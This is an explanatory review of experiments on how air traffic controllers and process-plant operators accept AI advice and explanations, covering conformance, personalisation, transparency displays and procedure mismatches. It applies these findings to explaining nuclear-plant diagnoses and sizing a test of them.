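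*Strategic Conformance*, Westin's doctoral thesis (2017), describes an experiment designed so that some of the advice was certain to match the controller's own solution. Sixteen experienced controllers worked through simulated traffic in which the same conflict came up four times without their knowing it, and the researchers recorded their solutions. In a later simulation, the controllers received advice on that conflict that looked automated but was actually a replay of either their own solution or a colleague's contrasting solution, which was also safe. The researchers also varied the difficulty of the traffic and whether the system needed the controller's consent or went ahead unless the controller objected.

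Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues', gave them higher agreement ratings and responded to them faster. Surprisingly, they still rejected 61 of 256 replays of their own solutions (23.8%), according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a page about the follow-up project.

That figure is a useful baseline for anyone testing a nuclear display. If experts reject nearly a quarter of the advice that copies their own work, a 30% rejection rate for advice that conflicts with a procedure would be weak evidence that the conflict matters. Testers need to compare that rate with the rejection rate for advice that matches the procedure, given under the same conditions.

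Westin looked for the cause of these rejections in several smaller studies. In one, five controllers received advice that supposedly came from either a person or a machine. They slightly preferred the human adviser in questionnaires, but their behavior in the simulator showed no such preference.

The controllers' inconsistency is a better explanation. Westin compared the solutions controllers produced without advice when the same conflict came up repeatedly. Each controller was consistent about the broad plan, such as whether to send one aircraft in front of the other or behind it, but not about details such as turning left or right and by how many degrees. Suppose a controller turns an aircraft right in four out of six attempts. Advice to turn right every time would match the controller's next attempt only about two times in three, even though it copies the controller's usual choice.

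The display also affected what controllers preferred. In *Automation transparency and personalized decision support* (2016), nine trainees used two versions of a diagram showing which headings and speeds would cause a conflict. With the more informative version, they more often solved conflicts by changing an aircraft's speed. The replayed advice came from solutions recorded with the simpler version, so it may no longer have matched what they wanted to do. They still accepted their own solutions slightly more often than other people's, but the difference was not significant, and a moderate effect would have been easy to miss with only nine people.

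### A personal style and a written procedure

A controller's style is a personal standard that varies from one attempt to the next and that nobody has reviewed. A controller who turns down a colleague's safe solution is expressing a preference. A nuclear procedure, by contrast, gives every operator the same entry conditions on every shift, and an operator who finds that none of them holds has no authority to start the procedure.

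The experiment also compared answers rather than reasons, which are what fail to match in the nuclear displays. Westin defines conformance by the machine's apparent problem-solving style, so a program could conform perfectly while calculating its advice in a way no controller would recognise. In the tube leak example, the network made the diagnosis an operator would have made, but its explanation included a feedwater heater.

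Operators might tolerate an odd explanation from a classifier more easily than controllers tolerated an unfamiliar solution, because the diagnosis still leads to the same procedure. Or they might tolerate it less, because a procedure has an authority that a personal preference lacks. The conformance experiments cannot show which is more likely.

Westin warns that conformal systems can influence acceptance and trust independently of how well they perform, and he calls for an ethical assessment before anyone builds one. An explanation that always named the procedure's entry conditions would look familiar to an operator and could have the same effect.

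Westin also suggests that some workplaces, such as an aircraft's flight deck, may be better off limiting individual differences. A nuclear control room is probably one of them, because two operators who check each other's readings need to see the same explanation. They could not easily discuss a diagnosis if the display tailored its reasons to each of them.

### Software that learns a controller's style

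Replayed solutions work only for a conflict that the controller has already solved. MAHALO, a European research project, tried to build software that could learn a controller's style and apply it to new conflicts. Westin, Borst and colleagues tested the software with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and reported the results in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. Their analysis covers 32 of the controllers because of errors in the data.

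The controllers first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic and advised them on conflicts. The advice came from one of three models:

- a personal model, based on that controller's earlier solutions
- a group model, based on the solutions of many controllers
- an optimal model, which ignored preferences and tried to keep the aircraft apart with as little detour as possible

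The display also had three levels of transparency. At the lowest level, controllers saw only a line for the new heading. The middle level added a diagram of the headings and speeds to avoid. The highest added a sentence explaining the solution, including how far apart the aircraft would pass. Each controller saw each combination of conditions in two conflicts, for a total of 18 runs.

Controllers could accept the advice as it stood or alter it, for example by adding five degrees to the turn. Those in Sweden could also reject it. They rated their agreement with each piece of advice from 0 to 100.

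| Simulation | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, conflict A | Optimal | Personal, group |
| Italy, conflict B | No overall difference | No overall difference |
| Sweden, conflict A | Personal, optimal | Group |
| Sweden, conflict B | Personal, group | Optimal |

Conformance did not work as expected, because personal advice did not always come first. It did well in Sweden, but it did not beat the optimal advice in conflict A. In Italy's conflict A, controllers preferred the optimal advice and changed it least, altering the planned distance between the aircraft by an average of 0.54 nautical miles, compared with 1.62 for personal advice.

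The Italian result is weak evidence against conformance, because controllers rated the optimal advice as closer to their own solution than the personal advice was, significantly so at the lowest level of transparency. The neural network had too little data to learn individual styles, so the researchers built each personal model from patterns in the controller's six solutions to the same conflict. Most controllers had varied those solutions, choosing a different aircraft or turning it the other way.

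The optimal model also gave different advice in the two countries. In Italy it advised an early turn of about 15 degrees, which left the aircraft 6 to 7 nautical miles apart as they passed. In Sweden the advice came later and the target separation was about 10.5 nautical miles. Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes an advisory system more acceptable, but this is a generous reading because the results varied with the conflict and the country.

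Transparency had no significant main effect on any measure, though controllers tended to react less favourably as the display explained more. To find out why, the researchers divided the controllers into those whose usual separation distance was close to the optimal advice and those whose distance was further from it. With more transparency, the closer half reacted about the same or more favourably, while the other half tended to agree with the advice less and change it more. In Italy's conflict B, at the highest transparency, the median change to the planned distance was zero in the closer half and 2.57 nautical miles in the other half.

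The pattern makes sense, since a controller who knows the intended distance can see that it differs from the one they would choose, but it is tentative. Seven measures, four combinations of country and conflict, and three transparency levels allow 84 comparisons between the halves, and about four would be significant by chance. The paper lists eleven significant differences, one of them in the opposite direction.

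If the pattern is real, designers should not judge an explanation by whether it increases acceptance. Westin and colleagues make the same point, and propose judging it by whether it helps the user decide if the advice suits the situation. An operator who learns from an explanation that the classifier ignored the pressurizer may reasonably be less willing to accept its diagnosis.

The experiment does not show what happens to trust, because none of the seven measures in the paper is a trust rating. MAHALO's research question included trust, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database.

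### A map of the rejected solutions

In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of explanation with 11 experts and 10 students at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. The experts were mostly instructors and averaged 15 years' experience as controllers. The students were in the last stage of their training.

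The advice came from a genetic algorithm, which generates many possible sets of flight paths, keeps mostly the better ones, and combines and alters them over many rounds. In the "black box" condition, controllers saw only the best solution and the instructions to give. In the heat map condition, they also saw the routes the algorithm had tested for each aircraft, with safe areas in green and dangerous ones in red. A controller advised to turn an aircraft right could see, for example, that a left turn led into a red area.

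This heat map shows what would happen to the aircraft under other instructions, which a controller can check against the traffic. In that respect it is closer to the "Why not something else?" button in the Chosun University design than to the coloured plant diagrams in nuclear displays, with which it shares little except the colours.

| Measure | Effect of adding the heat map | p-value |
|---|---|---|
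| Workload, from brain activity | Lower | .034 |
| Willingness to use the tool | Higher | .048 |
| Acceptance, from brain activity | Higher, but not significant | .070 |
| Expected effect on work performance | No clear change | .620 |

The first two results are significant only if each is judged alone, because a common correction for testing four outcomes would require a p-value below .0125. The workload effect was also small, accounting for 1.6% of the variation in the measure. Each controller completed one measured scenario per condition, after a warm-up.

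The lower workload may not be an advantage. The map may have made the advice easier to check, but controllers may instead have checked it less carefully. To find out which, the researchers would have needed to include some bad advice and count how often controllers rejected it. They measured neither appropriate reliance nor actual performance. The effect on work performance in the table is what controllers expected when asked questions such as whether the tool would make them faster.

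Experience affected willingness to use the tool more than the explanation did. Students were more willing than experts in both conditions (p = .002). In interviews, the experts favoured the black box because it was simple and resembled tools they already had. They worried that the heat map would clutter the screen and hide important information, and thought it more useful for training and planning. They also said the algorithm missed parts of their strategy, such as sharing delays fairly between flights.

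Controllers, particularly students, also said in the interviews that they sometimes doubted their own solution when the tool's advice differed from it. Whether this doubt helps or harms depends on whether the advice is better than their solution. Both groups reported limited trust in the tool, and the experts wanted more explanation before they would rely on it, even though they preferred the display that gave less.

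One way to reconcile those wishes is to give explanations only when someone needs them. Cartocci and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations were most valuable when controllers had to document a decision or when the advice conflicted with their own judgment. When the advice matched their judgment, an explanation was often unnecessary and could add to their workload.

### Explanations for a diagnosis

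Diagnosis, unlike conflict resolution, usually has only one right answer. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to diagnose anomalies with help from an AI agent. They randomly assigned each person to an agent of high, medium or low accuracy. Everyone completed one session with explanations of the agent's recommendations and one without.

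The researchers counted correct diagnoses and timed them, and used surveys for the other outcomes.

| Outcome | With explanations | Significant effect of the agent's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Higher | Yes |
| Trust | Higher | No |
| Situation awareness | Higher | No |
| Confidence in own answer | Higher | Yes |
| Mental workload | No improvement reported | Yes |

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening in a system and what is likely to happen next. The gain in performance contrasts with most of the clinical results.

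Less reassuringly, the experiment found no significant evidence that people trusted an accurate agent more than an inaccurate one, even though they should. But its design was better at detecting the effect of explanations, because each person worked both with and without them. To test the effect of accuracy, it compared different people, with about ten in each group if the groups were equal, and people vary a great deal in how readily they trust a machine. The experiment may therefore have missed a weak effect of accuracy on trust.

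If explanations raise trust in an inaccurate agent as much as in an accurate one, they can do harm even while average performance improves. Dutta and colleagues varied whether people got an explanation and how accurate the agent was, but not whether the explanation agreed with a procedure.

### How much nuclear operators should see

Shin and colleagues (2025) write that an explanation the operator does not understand can add to the confusion, and they cite Skraaning and Jamieson. The cited paper, *Human Performance Benefits of the Automation Transparency Design Principle*, reports an experiment on automation transparency, the principle that operators should be able to observe what an automatic system is doing and why. Its title does not suggest a study of confusion. Even if some displays in the experiment did confuse operators, the finding would apply only partly to relevance scores, because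 a display of an automatic system's goals and actions gives an operator different information from a ranking of 391 measurements.

The wider evidence on transparency is also inconclusive. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), a report for the American nuclear research programme, reviewed experiments on a well-known model of what automated agents should disclose. The model predicts that people will do better as an agent reveals more of its plans, reasoning and expected outcomes. Most of the experiments came from the US military.

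- Task performance sometimes improved as predicted, but did not follow the predicted trend in other cases.
- Effects on workload were mostly weak, or appeared in only some of its components.
- Trust rose convincingly in some experiments and only in parts of the data in others.
- Effects on situation awareness were small or absent.

Skraaning and colleagues found the evidence for the model unconvincing. They also noticed that designers had put the same kind of information at different levels of the model, so a disappointing result might reflect the particular display rather than the model itself. Their review gives reason to doubt that more explanation reliably helps, but it doesn't show that explanations confuse people, since that would require evidence that performance or understanding got worse.

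The report also gives an example of the opposite danger. Designers of the Boeing 737 MAX deliberately hid an automatic flight control function from the pilots, and the report treats the two fatal accidents as a failure of transparency design. Filtering a classifier's odd reasons off the screen is a similar choice on a smaller scale.

### Paper, screen and AI in a simulated chemical plant

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at the Politecnico di Torino that gave the same people both AI advice and written procedures. The 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. After about an hour of introduction and training, they faced three faults, each lasting 15 to 18 minutes. In the first, the pressure controller on a methanol tank failed, and they had to adjust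 a nitrogen valve by hand. In the second, the nitrogen supply itself failed. In the third, a failed temperature controller threatened to overheat the reactor.

The researchers divided the participants into four groups. The first used paper procedures and an alarm list without priorities. The second used the same procedures with alarms coloured by priority. The third had on-screen procedures and coloured alarms. The fourth had the same tools as the third, plus an AI system that recommended actions in a shortened procedure. The AI system combined a network of probable causes and effects with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

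After each fault, participants rated how helpful the procedures had been. The paper gives the scale as 1 to 5 in one place and 1 to 7 in another, but the scores appear to come from a five-point scale.

| Group | Fault 1 | Fault 2 | Fault 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, plain alarms | 4.14 | 4.05 | 3.62 |
| Paper, coloured alarms | 4.33 | 4.57 | 3.48 |
| On-screen, coloured alarms | 4.23 | 4.15 | 3.32 |
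| On-screen and AI, coloured alarms | 4.26 | 3.98 | 3.10 |

Ratings from the group with on-screen procedures and the group with added AI did not differ significantly for any fault. For the second fault, people with paper procedures and coloured alarms gave significantly higher ratings than the AI group. The question was about the procedures, which some people in the AI group barely used, so the higher ratings do not mean that the paper group had better support overall.

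Amazu and colleagues infer that adding AI did not harm the rest of the interface, but with 21 people per group in the analysis, they could have missed a moderate harm. They also collected data on workload, situation awareness, eye movements and performance, but left the effects on these for later analysis. The ratings alone do not show whether the AI group handled the faults any better.

The researchers' observations during the sessions are more informative about mismatches. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in a companion paper, *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, that many people in the AI group preferred the on-screen procedures. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to work through a procedure properly.

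Others tried to follow the procedure and the AI's advice at once. These largely repeated each other, but participants were sometimes confused and thought the two conflicted. Their performance suffered, they trusted the AI less, and some stopped using it and followed only the procedure.

This experiment comes closest to the nuclear problem, and it supports the concern about confusion better than the transparency research does. It also shows that a perceived conflict can do damage even when the real one is small or absent. A short recommendation and a full procedure may call for the same action in different words, or list steps in a different order, and someone under pressure may not notice that they agree. Amazu and colleagues recommend using exactly the same terms in procedures and on displays. Designers could apply this advice to the entry-condition table that Cho and Lee proposed in 2026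 by copying the procedure's wording into both the table and the explanation.

Amazu and colleagues do not say how many participants saw a conflict, and they did not create conflicts on purpose. The participants who tried to use both sources may already have been struggling, in which case their confusion was partly a result of poor performance. Few participants had worked in a control room. Licensed operators know their procedures far better, so they might recognise an equivalent instruction at once or notice real differences that students would miss.

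During the third fault, a supervisor told participants to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, but none of them did, because so many other alarms were sounding that they felt they had to respond. A rule that entry conditions take precedence over the classifier may be equally hard to follow when the screen is full of red markers.

To avoid confusion, Amazu and colleagues suggest hiding the AI's advice at first and letting operators ask for it when they cannot solve the problem themselves. Cho and Lee want the main diagnosis always visible. Hiding it would protect the operator's independent judgment but waste much of the time gained by an early diagnosis. In the Torino experiment, the AI gave some suggestions so early that researchers could ask their first question about the situation in the second minute, compared with about the sixth for the other groups.

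### Testing agreement with a procedure

None of these five experiments deliberately varied whether advice or its explanation agreed with a written procedure, though two varied agreement with a person's own solution.

| Experiment | Participants | Agreement that the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Westin, first study | 16 controllers | Advice and the controller's own solution |
| Westin and colleagues, MAHALO | 34 controllers | Advice and personal or group preferences |
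| Cartocci and colleagues | 11 experts, 10 students | None |
| Dutta and colleagues | 30 people | None |
| Amazu and colleagues | 92 people, mostly students | None, but some perceived conflicts with the procedure |

Researchers could adapt Westin's replay method to fill the gap. They could record simulated tube leaks and show operators the same correct diagnosis with one of two explanations, one naming the pressurizer and the other the feedwater heater. Because the diagnosis and the plant readings would be identical, any difference in acceptance would come from the explanation. Researchers would also have to show the same two explanations with wrong diagnoses, to test whether an explanation that matches operators' procedure improves their judgment or only raises their trust.

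A rough calculation shows how large the test would have to be. Suppose operators accept a share p₁ of correct diagnoses with a matching explanation and p₂ with a mismatched one. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of decisions needed in each condition is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If p₁ is 76%, the rate at which controllers accepted their own solutions, and a mismatch lowers it to 66%, n is about 320, or 20 operators each making 16 decisions per condition. The actual number would differ somewhat because decisions by the same operator are not independent. Testing whether the explanation affects right and wrong diagnoses differently would take roughly twice as many decisions per condition to detect a difference of the same size.

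Twenty licensed operators are hard to recruit, and students may not be a good substitute when the question is about familiarity with procedures. Idaho National Laboratory has begun to compare groups of users in a related area, answers from a language model. In *Trustworthiness and Trust*, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025) describe experiments on how colour-coding the answers affects people's behaviour, trust and eye movements. They were extending the work from university students to the laboratory's employees. They expect that when a model's answer contradicts expectations, people who know nuclear plants well will foresee particular risks that students could easily overlook.
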